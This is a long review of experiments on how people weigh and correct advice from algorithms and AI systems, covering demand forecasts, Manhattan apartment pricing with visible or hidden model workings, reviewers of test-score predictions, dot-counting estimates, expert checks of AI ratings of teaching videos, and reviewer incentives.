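Equal weights are a simplification, but a reasonable one. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people moved on average 41% of the way towards advice from a personal AI system and 44% of the way towards advice from a human expert. When they saw recommendations from both an enterprise AI system and a personal one, the weights that best described their final forecasts were 0.37 for the enterprise system, 0.28 for the personal system and 0.35 for their own first estimate.

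Such averages can't show whether people vary the weight from case to case, which is central to the theory. They also depend on the method. A different calculation in the same experiment gave a weight of 0.55 for the human expert's advice. Both methods confined the weights to between 0 and 1, a common choice that assumes people end up somewhere between their first estimate and the advice. A participant who moved from 202.5 to the ideal 218.5 after seeing a forecast of 211 would have a weight of advice of 1.88. Lowering that to 1 would make it look like blind acceptance. Someone who moved from 270 to the ideal 286 after seeing the same forecast would have a weight of −0.27, which would be raised to 0, so they would seem to have ignored the algorithm.

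### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiment, the private feature was always low in one condition, always high in another, and mixed in the third. A constant weight does little harm in the first two conditions, because a person who finds a suitable weight can use it for every product. In the mixed condition, the right weight changes from one product to the next. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that prediction errors were 20% to 61% higher in the mixed condition.

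This is good evidence that people struggled to tell the two kinds of product apart, or at least to act on the difference, but it doesn't show why. They may have been unable to judge how much the private feature mattered, or may not have realised that the algorithm ignored it.

The second experiment tested the latter explanation by telling participants which features the algorithm used. Prediction errors fell by 25%. The researchers call this disclosure *feature transparency*. Because it covers only a model's inputs, a company could use it even if nobody can explain how the model works. Showing people the data used to train the algorithm did not help significantly. In principle, a careful participant could have worked out from those data which features the algorithm had available, but a plain statement is far easier to use.

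The benefit of disclosure suggests that some of the under-adjustment was reasonable given what people had been told. A participant might know that the private feature adds 75 units but think there is an even chance that the algorithm has already counted it. To balance the risk of counting the feature twice against the risk of leaving it out, the participant might add half of the 75 units. The resulting forecast of 248.5 makes only half of the needed correction, even if the participant is not anchored on the algorithm's number. A participant who also had a confident estimate of total demand could use the gap between 270 and 211 as a clue that something was missing, but disclosure removes the need to infer this.

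For products with a low private feature, even someone who was sure that the algorithm had left the feature out should have added only 7.5 units, so uncertainty about the algorithm's inputs does not justify the larger changes participants made. Those changes came from forecasting all of demand again, including the part the algorithm had already forecast correctly.

In the third experiment, the researchers designed an intervention to stop participants from averaging and have them depart from the algorithm only when their private information gave them reason to. Errors fell by 34%, compared with 25% from disclosure, but the two figures come from separate experiments and the gap is not large.

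### Asking for the adjustment instead of the forecast

The idea behind the third experiment had already appeared in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, which compares two questions a company could ask its staff. The company could ask for a complete forecast, or it could ask how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information the algorithm does not use. In both cases, the answer becomes an input to the algorithm.

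Suppose the participant in the earlier example underestimates demand by 16 units by treating the public feature as worth 64 units instead of 80. A complete forecast includes this mistake. A participant who only has to state the adjustment never thinks about the public feature, and correctly answers 75 for one product and 7.5 for the other. But if the mistake is about the private feature, and the participant thinks it is worth 59 units instead of 75, asking only for the adjustment does not help, because the adjusted forecast is 270, the same as the participant's own.

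The paper proves a general version of this result. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random errors in using the public information and shrinks with their random errors in using the private information. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster, even one who is consistently wrong. An algorithm can learn from past forecasts that someone always undervalues the public feature by a fifth and correct for it, but it can't correct for random errors, which differ each time. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

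Jones and Brown, in *The division of labor between human and computer*, tested whether people would adopt the ideal strategy on their own, which was to leave the modelled information to the model, think only about the information it left out, and adjust its advice accordingly. People who had the knowledge this strategy required were no more likely to follow it than people without that knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone will be enough. A form with a box for the adjustment, and none for a complete forecast, would make the better strategy obvious.

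### From two features to real work

The demand task was unusually easy for reviewers because it had only one private feature, which appeared as a number and had the same effect on every product. People at work may have a dozen pieces of information that a model lacks, most of them vague, and may have no idea how much to adjust for each.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) used a more realistic set of features and found no gain from disclosure. In the study, 664 people predicted the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, with help from a model. They saw eight features of each house, such as its age, heating and number of bathrooms. Some features were more informative than others, and the model did not use all of them. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after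 each one, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. The most accurate 10% received an extra $6, which doubled their pay.

Some participants learned during practice that the model lacked certain features, and some were also reminded which ones each time they made a prediction. The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but their predictions did not become more accurate. Among people with less experience browsing for homes, mentioning the missing features only during practice made their predictions worse. Reminders that named the specific features offset this harm.

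The results may differ because participants in the housing study had to judge the value of several features at once. Knowing that a model leaves out the heating system is of little use to someone who can't estimate how much good heating adds to a price. The prompts may also have led people to blend some of their own judgment into the estimate for every house, which is the mistake described by the theory of naive advice weighting. Still, people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone in every condition, including the one without prompts, so they had made some use of what they knew.

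Real models also differ from the experimental algorithm in a way that could make disclosure backfire. The algorithm dropped the private feature, so its forecasts were too low by the feature's full effect. A model fitted to past demand would include the feature's average effect in its constant. Suppose the private feature is 10 for half of all products and 100 for the other half, and is unrelated to the public feature. On average it adds 41.25 units, so the fitted model would forecast 252.25 instead of 211. The forecast would then need to be raised by 33.75 units for a product with a private feature of 100, and lowered by the same amount for a product with a private feature of 10.

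A reviewer who is told only that the model ignores the feature might add the full 75 units to the forecast for the first product. The result, 327.25, is about 41 units too high (a share corrected of 2.2), which is worse than leaving the forecast alone. Planners could make the same mistake with promotions if the software has learned from sales figures that already include past promotions. They need to estimate how far this month's promotion differs from the usual level, not what it adds compared with no promotion. A useful disclosure would state what the model leaves out and what typical value its forecast already reflects.

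People may also not know how much of their own evidence the model shares. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. In their theory, the recommendation adds little when it rests on evidence the person is already using. A reviewer who then treats it as an independent second opinion will become too confident in what the shared evidence suggests.

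Some private information can't be put into a list of features. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises Flicker's (2025) test of a method for using such information. Managers give a forecast, and the method corrects it for their usual biases, converts it into a range of likely demand and calculates how much stock to order. Across eight experiments, including some in which the clues were images or sounds, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and algorithms working alone. The gains suggest that people can hold useful but messy information and still be poor at turning it into a decision.

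Some evidence from workplaces also suggests that people can choose well when to override an algorithm. In a field experiment on loan applications by Wang and colleagues (2025), described in the same introduction, evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either evaluators or the algorithm alone. This held in all four scenarios, which varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The advantage grew when evaluators treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations as a sign that something was wrong. Participants in the mixed condition failed to do something similar, although they had to weigh a missing feature rather than look for signs of a flawed recommendation.

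Giving staff more insight into a model can also make them override it too readily. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted fewer recommendations from a model they could interpret than from an equally good one they couldn't, and they performed worse. After interviewing 14 employees, the researchers attributed this partly to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand the model better than they do. A list of inputs reveals much less than an interpretable model, but it could have the same effect, because almost any model leaves out something that a reviewer could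 use to justify changing its forecast.

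## Apartment prices: correcting a model's large mistakes

Staff at the fashion company overrode an interpretable model too readily. In experiments on apartment prices, people had the opposite problem, staying closer to a model's worst estimates when they could see how it worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the four experiments, which involved 3,800 people. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

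The participants were members of the public in the United States, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated what flats on the Upper West Side of Manhattan had sold for, with help from a simple linear model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers fitted the model to sales from 2013 to 2015, and it explained 82% of the variation in prices. But it overvalues extra bathrooms. It prices a 726-square-foot flat at $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three, even though the extra bathrooms would take space from the other rooms.

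### The first experiment

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups, one of which had no model. Two groups had a version of the model that used only bathrooms and floor area. The remaining two had a version that also used bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. For each version, one group could see the weight on every feature and how they added up to the price, and the other group saw only the price.

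For each ordinary flat, both versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, and they were almost equally accurate overall. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. Differences between the four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from the quality of its advice.

Participants practised on 10 flats and learned the true price after each one. They then estimated the prices of 12 new flats without feedback. For each new flat, participants who had the model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

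The first ten of these flats had ordinary layouts, and the last two had unusual ones. The eleventh was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature version of the model priced it at $1.2 million and the other version priced it at $1.1 million. The researchers invented the twelfth flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions priced it at $1.5 million.

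The researchers put the unusual apartments last so that algorithm aversion would not affect how people treated the ordinary ones. This order also resembles many real jobs, where a reviewer sees a very bad output only after a long run of reasonable ones.

### Ordinary flats and odd ones

The model helped people with the ordinary flats, but they would have done better still by copying its figures:

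| Estimate | Average error on the ten ordinary flats |
|---|---|
| Model's figure, unchanged | about $165,000 |
| People with the model | $232,000 to $248,000, depending on the group |
| People without the model | $331,000 |

The first row is calculated from the prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for each flat. People who were given the model typically made estimates about $150,000 away from its figure, and these changes made their estimates worse by roughly $70,000 on average. They had little information to add, because including the six features missing from the smaller model barely improved its accuracy. Raising a price because the flat was near the subway, for example, probably added noise.

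The results differed for the real flat with two bathrooms. People with the model came closer to the true price than the model did, but people who had never seen the model came closer still. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, those with the model were presumably just as able to recognize that the flat was worth less, but the model's figure kept their estimates high. For both odd flats, people with the model gave higher prices than people without it, which the researchers attribute to anchoring.

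The demand experiments showed the same combination of faults. An ideal reviewer would have accepted the model's price estimates for the ten ordinary apartments and almost ignored its estimates for the two unusual ones.

Even so, giving people the model may be better than giving them nothing. It reduced their errors by about $94,000 per ordinary flat, or $940,000 over ten. On the flat with two bathrooms, it can't have increased the average error by more than about $550,000, because the model's own error was no larger than that and people did better than the model. With one such flat for every ten ordinary ones, the model reduces the total error. But this calculation treats every dollar of error as equally bad, which doesn't suit a bank that can absorb many small mistakes but not one loan for twice the value of a flat.

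### How much of the error people removed

The flat is invented and has no true price, so the share of the model's error that people corrected can't be calculated exactly. Estimates from people who worked without the model would be a natural benchmark, but the chart of average answers for this flat omits that group. The researchers have released their data and code, which would allow a more exact calculation.

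Sales of similar flats give a rough estimate of the invented flat's value. Four of the real flats in the experiments had one bedroom and between 750 and 925 square feet. They sold for $649,000, $849,000, $925,000 and $1,170,000, an average of about $900,000. If the invented flat was worth that much, the model's price of $1.5 million was about $600,000 too high.

| Version of the model | Average answer | Cut | Estimated share corrected |
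|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible workings | $1.48 million | $20,000 | 0.03 |
| Eight features, visible workings | $1.38 million | $120,000 | 0.20 |
| Two features, hidden workings | $1.36 million | $140,000 | 0.23 |
| Eight features, hidden workings | $1.25 million | $250,000 | 0.42 |

All four groups under-adjusted, and this doesn't depend on the exact benchmark. If the flat was worth as much as the most expensive of the four flats, $1,170,000, the shares of the error removed would range from 0.06 to 0.76. If it was worth as little as the cheapest, the range would be 0.02 to 0.29. Even under the most generous of these assumptions, the group that saw the simple formula removed almost none of the error.

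These are group averages, and an average close to the model's price doesn't mean everyone accepted that price. Some participants may have cut it sharply while others raised it.

People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its price for the invented flat, and their estimates for the flat with two bathrooms were less accurate. The researchers had expected the workings to help. Someone who can see that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom has the information needed to work out why $1.5 million is too much.

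For the flat with two bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings did not stay significantly closer to its figure, which seems to conflict with their lower accuracy. The researchers' measure of distance may explain this. It ignored direction, so a person who raised an inflated price by $200,000 counted as moving as far from the model's figure as one who cut it by $200,000. The researchers took direction into account in the fourth experiment.

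People from elsewhere in the country might have found all Manhattan prices absurd and been unable to tell which were wrong, so the second experiment divided prices by ten, to match typical American ones, and repeated the test with 750 new people. The results were very similar. The model now priced the invented flat at $150,000, and average answers ranged from $146,000 with the simple visible formula to $122,000 with the hidden eight-feature version.

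### Why visible workings made correction worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is information overload. Seeing so many weights and sums on the screen may have distracted people from noticing that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The second is anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction, which participants in the first two experiments could still see when they gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula could work out its prediction fairly well. On ordinary flats their guesses were off by an average of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. For the invented flat, an accurate guess was close to $1.5 million. People with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that any sensible model would allow for the strange layout, and this lower guess was a better anchor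 for their own estimate.

Neither explanation fits all of the results. If overload were the main cause, people should have done worst with the visible eight-feature model, which put the most numbers on the screen. They did make the largest errors of the four groups on ordinary flats, though only by about $16,000. But on the invented flat they cut the price by $120,000, compared with $20,000 for people who saw the shorter formula. This fits anchoring better, since the longer formula was much harder to work out. The comparison is only suggestive, because the number of features had no reliable overall effect on how far people moved from the model in the first experiment and only a marginal one in the second.

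The fourth experiment, however, used only the two-feature model and removed the guessing step, so people had no guess to anchor on. Those who could see the model's workings still priced the invented flat $110,000 higher than those who couldn't, close to the $120,000 gap in the first experiment. Anchoring on the guess therefore can't be the main reason for the gap.

Another possibility is that a short formula is persuasive, though the experiments did not test this. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each looks like a reason for the high price, and someone who has followed the arithmetic may feel they have already checked the price. Someone who sees only $1.5 million has to ask whether the apartment seems worth that much. The researchers did not record what participants were thinking, so they can't tell whether people missed the odd layout or noticed it and accepted the price anyway.

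### Estimating before seeing the model

In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's for each one, and gave a final answer.

With this procedure, seeing the model's workings no longer made people correct it less on either odd flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think estimating first made people look carefully at each flat. It also gave them a different anchor, their own estimate of the price.

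This is encouraging, but the third experiment is weaker evidence for estimating first than it may seem. All of its participants estimated first, so no comparison group saw the model straight away. Unlike in the earlier experiments, participants also practised on three flats instead of ten and did not guess the model's predictions. The result is only that people who could see the model's workings did no worse than people who could not, and both groups could still have left most of the error in place.

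The experiment also measured the weight of advice, which was 0.64 for both visible versions and 0.55 and 0.60 for the hidden ones. The researchers found no significant difference in their planned comparison of the simplest visible model with the most complex hidden one. But when they compared both visible versions with both hidden ones in an appendix, they found that people gave more weight to models with visible workings. A fifth group saw the same figures under the label "Human Expert" and gave them a weight of 0.61, so the label made little difference.

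Weights of about 0.6 may explain why even the better groups fell so far short of a full correction. If someone thinks the invented flat is worth $900,000 and gives the model's $1.5 million a weight of 0.6, their answer is 0.6 × $1.5 million + 0.4 × $0.9 million = $1.26 million, and the share corrected is 0.4. That answer is close to the $1.25 million average of the group that corrected most in the first experiment. People who noticed the problem may still have given the model its usual weight, as the theory of naive advice weighting predicts.

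A smaller study that the researchers ran beforehand shows how an organisation could lose the benefit of estimating first. For each flat in turn, people estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those who had the visible two-feature model soon began to give first estimates close to its predictions, probably because they had learned the formula and started using it themselves. This helps on ordinary flats, where the formula works well. On an unusual flat, a reviewer who has absorbed the formula would make the same mistake as the model, and their agreement would make the wrong price look correct.

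The researchers avoided this in the experiment by collecting all the estimates before introducing the model, but reviewers who use the same system every day already know how it works. An organisation might instead ask for first estimates from people who do not normally see the system's outputs.

### Pointing out the odd layout

The fourth experiment tested a warning. The 800 participants estimated prices for five ordinary flats, then an invented one, another ordinary one and a second invented one. Both invented flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was the 726-square-foot flat used before, and the other was only 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red message above each invented flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show the message in an earlier version of the paper. It told participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take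 this into account.

| Group | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | Estimated share corrected | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible workings, no message | $1.43 million | 0.12 | $1.03 million |
| Hidden workings, no message | $1.32 million | 0.30 | $0.92 million |
| Visible workings, message | $1.27 million | 0.38 | $0.89 million |
| Hidden workings, message | $1.27 million | 0.38 | $0.84 million |

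The shares again assume that the larger flat was worth $900,000. The message lowered people's answers for both flats. Among people who saw it, there was no longer a significant difference between those who could see the model's formula and those who couldn't. For people who could see the formula, the message roughly tripled the share of the error they corrected on the larger flat.

But people who read the message still left more than half of the estimated error in place. Even the best group priced the 350-square-foot flat at $840,000 on average, after a warning that something about it was unusual. That is more than the sale price of any of the seven real flats of 532 to 550 square feet used across the experiments, none of which sold for more than $824,000.

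The result fits the overload explanation, because a message that directs attention to the layout should help most when the screen is crowded. However, the message also included a request to take the layout into account in their predictions, which some people may have read as a hint to change the price. A neutral message that stated the number of bedrooms and bathrooms would have separated the two effects.

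The warning was also more accurate than any a real system could give, because the researchers knew which flats were odd and showed the message on those flats and no others. They suggest that a company could train a second model to detect unusual cases. That model would sometimes flag ordinary cases, and people might then change good figures, which participants already did too often without any warning. After enough false alarms, people might also stop reading the message.

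Even a perfect detector of unusual cases would miss some large errors. In the first experiment, an ordinary flat with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet sold for $2.53 million, but the model priced it at $2 million. The $530,000 error was about as large in dollars as the error on the unusual two-bathroom flat, though much smaller as a proportion of the price. Nothing in the ordinary flat's layout would have triggered a warning. Comparing the output with an independent estimate might catch such an error, if the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish bad outputs from reasonable ones.

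### How far the results apply

The experiments are large, and in all three where people did not estimate first, they corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom flat less when they could see its workings. But all the evidence comes from three odd flats, which the model overpriced for the same reason. The experiments do not show how people would respond to a price that was far too low, or to an error with no visible cause.

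The participants also had little at stake, because they received a fixed payment of $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of their accuracy. They used the model only briefly. An experienced estate agent would probably be much more suspicious of a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms than they were. An agent would also have private information more useful than the listing, such as the condition of the building, and might improve on the model for ordinary flats too.

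The experiments also do not show that organisations should hide how their models work. Visible workings have other uses, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula themselves to find flats that the model would overprice. Looking for a model's weak points in advance, with time to try strange inputs, is a different job from pricing one flat after another. The researchers suggest hiding the workings until the reviewer asks for them, but they did not test this.

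Studies of explanations in other tasks have found similar results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. People and AI together were no more accurate with the explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. According to research reviewed in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), overly complex explanations can mislead people when the AI is wrong, but explanations of cause and effect have helped people recognise when it is unreliable.

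These mixed results may have arisen because people judge explanations by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems, and the features that made people trust an explanation were not the ones that predicted a correct answer. Overall, the teams did not rely too much on AI. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, while wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. This is a reason to worry about reviewers who have absorbed a model's formula, since their own estimates will tend to agree with its mistakes.

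These newer studies count answers as right or wrong, so they can't show whether people correct a smaller share of a large error than of a small one. They do support hiding the model's output at first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers made people much more accurate on the 46 items it got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. In another version of the task, people answered the smaller questions that made up each problem and did not see the model's answers. Their results did not show the same imbalance.

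## Reviewers who leave the least accurate scores unchanged

The flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms gave people a visible reason to doubt the model's price. At work, a bad output often looks just like a good one. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people reviewed scores with no such visible sign of error. They changed the least accurate scores slightly less often than the rest, and by smaller amounts.

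The 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how well American high school students had done on a national maths test. They gave each prediction as a percentile, so 70 means the student did better than 70% of test takers. For each of 20 students, they saw a profile of nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. Before each block of five profiles, they chose whether to get recommended scores from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

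One group of 108 people had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged if they chose to use it, and they chose the model 66% of the time. The other 184 could change the recommendation first, and they chose the model about 73% of the time. People who could make changes were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41), but their average error was slightly larger, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

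Sele and Chugunova counted a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the student's true result. About a quarter of the recommendations had errors that large.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that people changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average change, when they made one | 11.3 percentiles | 9.6 percentiles |
| Average change, counting unchanged scores as zero | 7.2 percentiles | 5.8 percentiles |

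The last row, calculated from the other two, is an upper bound on the average share of the large errors that people corrected. Even if every change had been in the right direction, that share would have been at most 5.8 / 26, or 0.22. The real figure must be lower, because many of these errors were larger than 26 percentiles and some changes surely went the wrong way.

### Could anyone have spotted the bad scores?

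Participants saw only the nine facts that the model used, and they never learned a student's true result. Suppose a profile suggests a strong student and the model recommends 72, but the student had a bad day and scored 40. The error is 32 percentiles, but 72 may still have been the best prediction anyone could make from the profile. Sorting recommendations by how wrong they turned out to be therefore groups them partly by chance events that participants could not have foreseen.

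Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain why reviewers left the least accurate scores unchanged. The researchers paid up to 15 Swiss francs for one randomly chosen prediction, and nothing if it was off by more than 25 percentiles. Anyone who left an error larger than that unchanged would therefore earn no bonus for that prediction.

If no participant could recognise large errors, participants should have changed the least accurate recommendations about as often as the rest. They changed them slightly less often, perhaps because these recommendations looked especially plausible. Participants were less likely to change very high or very low recommendations, which may have come from profiles where most of the facts pointed the same way. When such a student did much better or worse than the profile suggested, the model would have been badly wrong, and a participant reading the profile would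 have agreed with it. Sele and Chugunova did not test this explanation.

The difference may also be due to the particular profiles used. Everyone saw the same 20 students, so the large errors came from only about five of them. The statistical tests allow for differences between participants but not between profiles, which makes the gap of four percentage points look more certain than it is.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". Their experiment shows that reviewers won't catch errors they have no way to see, but it is much weaker evidence about extreme errors, because a recommendation of 72 for a promising student doesn't look absurd.

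The clearer fault was that people changed too many scores. The recommended number was already filled in, so accepting it took no effort, yet they changed 63% of the recommendations despite having almost no useful information to add. Changes in a random direction mainly damage good scores. Moving a score by 10 percentiles turns an error of 30 into either 20 or 40, which still averages 30, but it turns an error of 2 into either 8 or 12, which averages 10. The small overall loss of accuracy is about what we would expect if people could barely tell whether to raise or lower a score.

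### An algorithm that was always too low

Reviewers have a better chance of correcting an algorithm that always errs in the same direction. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) asked 1,263 people to estimate the number of dots in each of 16 images. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. People made a first guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again, earning more the closer they came. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas at the edges of the image and scaled up the result. Its estimates were always too low because the dots were denser in the middle.

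One group got no further help. In all 16 rounds, their second guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first, and they followed it about as closely at the end as at the start. Walter wrote in an article about European AI law for The Parliament Magazine that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

The full results reflect better on the participants. *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), a revised version of the paper, puts less emphasis on their failure to learn. It compares the algorithm's estimates with people's guesses, and also covers the groups that got an explanation of the algorithm, the true answer after each round, or both.

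| Help that people received | Distance from the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy | Rounds in which the algorithm beat people's own guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smallest | Baseline | 14 of 16 |
| Explanation | Larger | No better, possibly worse | 13 of 16 |
| True answers | Slightly larger | Better | 2 of 16 |
| Both | Largest | About the same | 4 of 16 |

People without help improved most of their answers by moving towards the algorithm's estimate. For example, someone who thinks an image of 2,000 dots contains 600 should accept an estimate of 1,200, even though that is still far too low.

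The explanation marked the three areas on the image and described how the algorithm used them, but did not mention that the algorithm's estimates would be too low. People who saw the explanation moved their own estimates further from the algorithm's without becoming more accurate. They could have treated the algorithm's estimate as a minimum and added to it, but Biermann and colleagues found no sign that they did. Some entered absurdly low guesses instead, and leaving these out of the analysis made the explanation look much less harmful. The researchers interpret the results to mean that people could detect the bias but not correct it.

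Seeing the true answers helped, probably because each one gave people a good starting point for the next image. A person may have no idea what 2,000 dots look like but can still see that a new image has about half as many as the last. In many jobs, this kind of feedback takes months to arrive or never does.

Another 302 people received both kinds of help and saw two types of image in turn. One type had a dense centre. In the other, the dots were spread evenly, so the algorithm's estimates were accurate, and people followed it more closely on those images. They could therefore judge when to rely on it, at least when the relevant difference was easy to see and they learned the answer every time.

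### Experts checking an AI's ratings

Experts who can check an output against the original material should notice more of its errors. In *EduPanel* (July 2026), Dong, Lin and Lee asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated the videos on their own. They then saw the scores and reasons given by EduPanel, an AI system for rating such videos, recorded how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings.

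The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. The analysis covers 26 of these errors, all of which an expert could have verified from the video.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Unlike the people predicting test results, they noticed large errors more often than small ones, presumably because they had the video to check against. But they still missed 45% of four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, such as a 5 in place of a 1.

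Reviewers probably perform worse than these rates indicate, because the researchers excluded errors that required outside knowledge. One biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so they would have had trouble judging any score that depended on this point.

Experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise bad outputs without changing their ratings. But the experts were revising their own earlier ratings, not the AI's scores. Suppose an expert had given a video 4 for pacing and then saw a planted score of 1. Keeping the 4 rejects the error completely, so if 4 is the best answer, the share corrected is 100%. The low revision rate is therefore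 not evidence of under-adjustment.

The direction of the revisions is more informative. According to the paper, 17% of the revised ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one. The planted errors therefore had little effect, since this is only about 11 of 312 ratings. The experts might have resisted the errors less if, like many reviewers, they had seen the AI's score before forming a view.

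The AI's genuine scores seem to have helped a little. After seeing them, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the benchmark had used the AI's comments. When the benchmark comes only from the experts' first ratings, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI.

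### From noticing an error to correcting it

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it, decide to act and then change the output by enough. Suppose reviewers notice half of all bad outputs, change 80% of the ones they notice, and remove 40% of the error when they do. On average, they remove only 16% of the error (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4). Training them to notice every bad output would raise this only to 32%.

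The help reviewers need therefore depends on which step is failing. The EduPanel experts missed more than half of the planted errors, so they needed help noticing them. People who read the explanation of the dot-counting algorithm needed a way to work out how much to add. The students in Zurich were willing to change scores but had no good grounds for choosing which ones.

Even a little extra work can deter people from flagging automated outputs as wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. The second group marked fewer figures as incorrect, although both groups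 saw the same tables. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

The kind of error made a much bigger difference. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count. A reviewer can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but has to understand the rules to see that a correctly copied number is the wrong one.

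### Paying people to find errors

Paying reviewers for accuracy can reward them for not checking. Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 outputs right, and a reviewer catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as the EduPanel experts. The reviewer would fix about two of the five errors but make nine or ten correct outputs wrong, leaving about 88 right. Accepting every output would leave 95 right and earn a larger bonus. At these rates, reviewing improves accuracy only if more than about 19% of the outputs are wrong.

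The organisation may still want the review if a missed error is more than about four times as bad for it as a false alarm. But a bonus that counts all mistakes equally gives the reviewer no reason to act on that difference.

General bonuses have had little effect in experiments. Beck and colleagues offered some participants an extra £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that a bonus did not raise overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Among people working without help, however, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the items that the AI got wrong. The bonus may have made them try harder on difficult items, but they never saw the AI's answers, so the result doesn't show that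 it would make them better at checking an AI.

How reviewers are paid seems to matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's overreliance on AI to badly designed rewards. In its image classification experiment with 180 people, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint results of people and AI. Fixed incentives defeated their purpose because they led participants to behave strategically. A reviewer who received a simple bonus for every rejected output could easily exploit it by rejecting everything.

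Li and Fan, in *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, tested a more specific reward, paying people to identify and correct biased predictions. In their first experiment, this reduced bias compared with a control group without making the predictions less accurate. In the second, its advantage over a reward for accuracy depended on people's need for cognition, the motivation to engage in effortful thinking. People with more of this trait reduced bias further in response to the reward for correcting bias.

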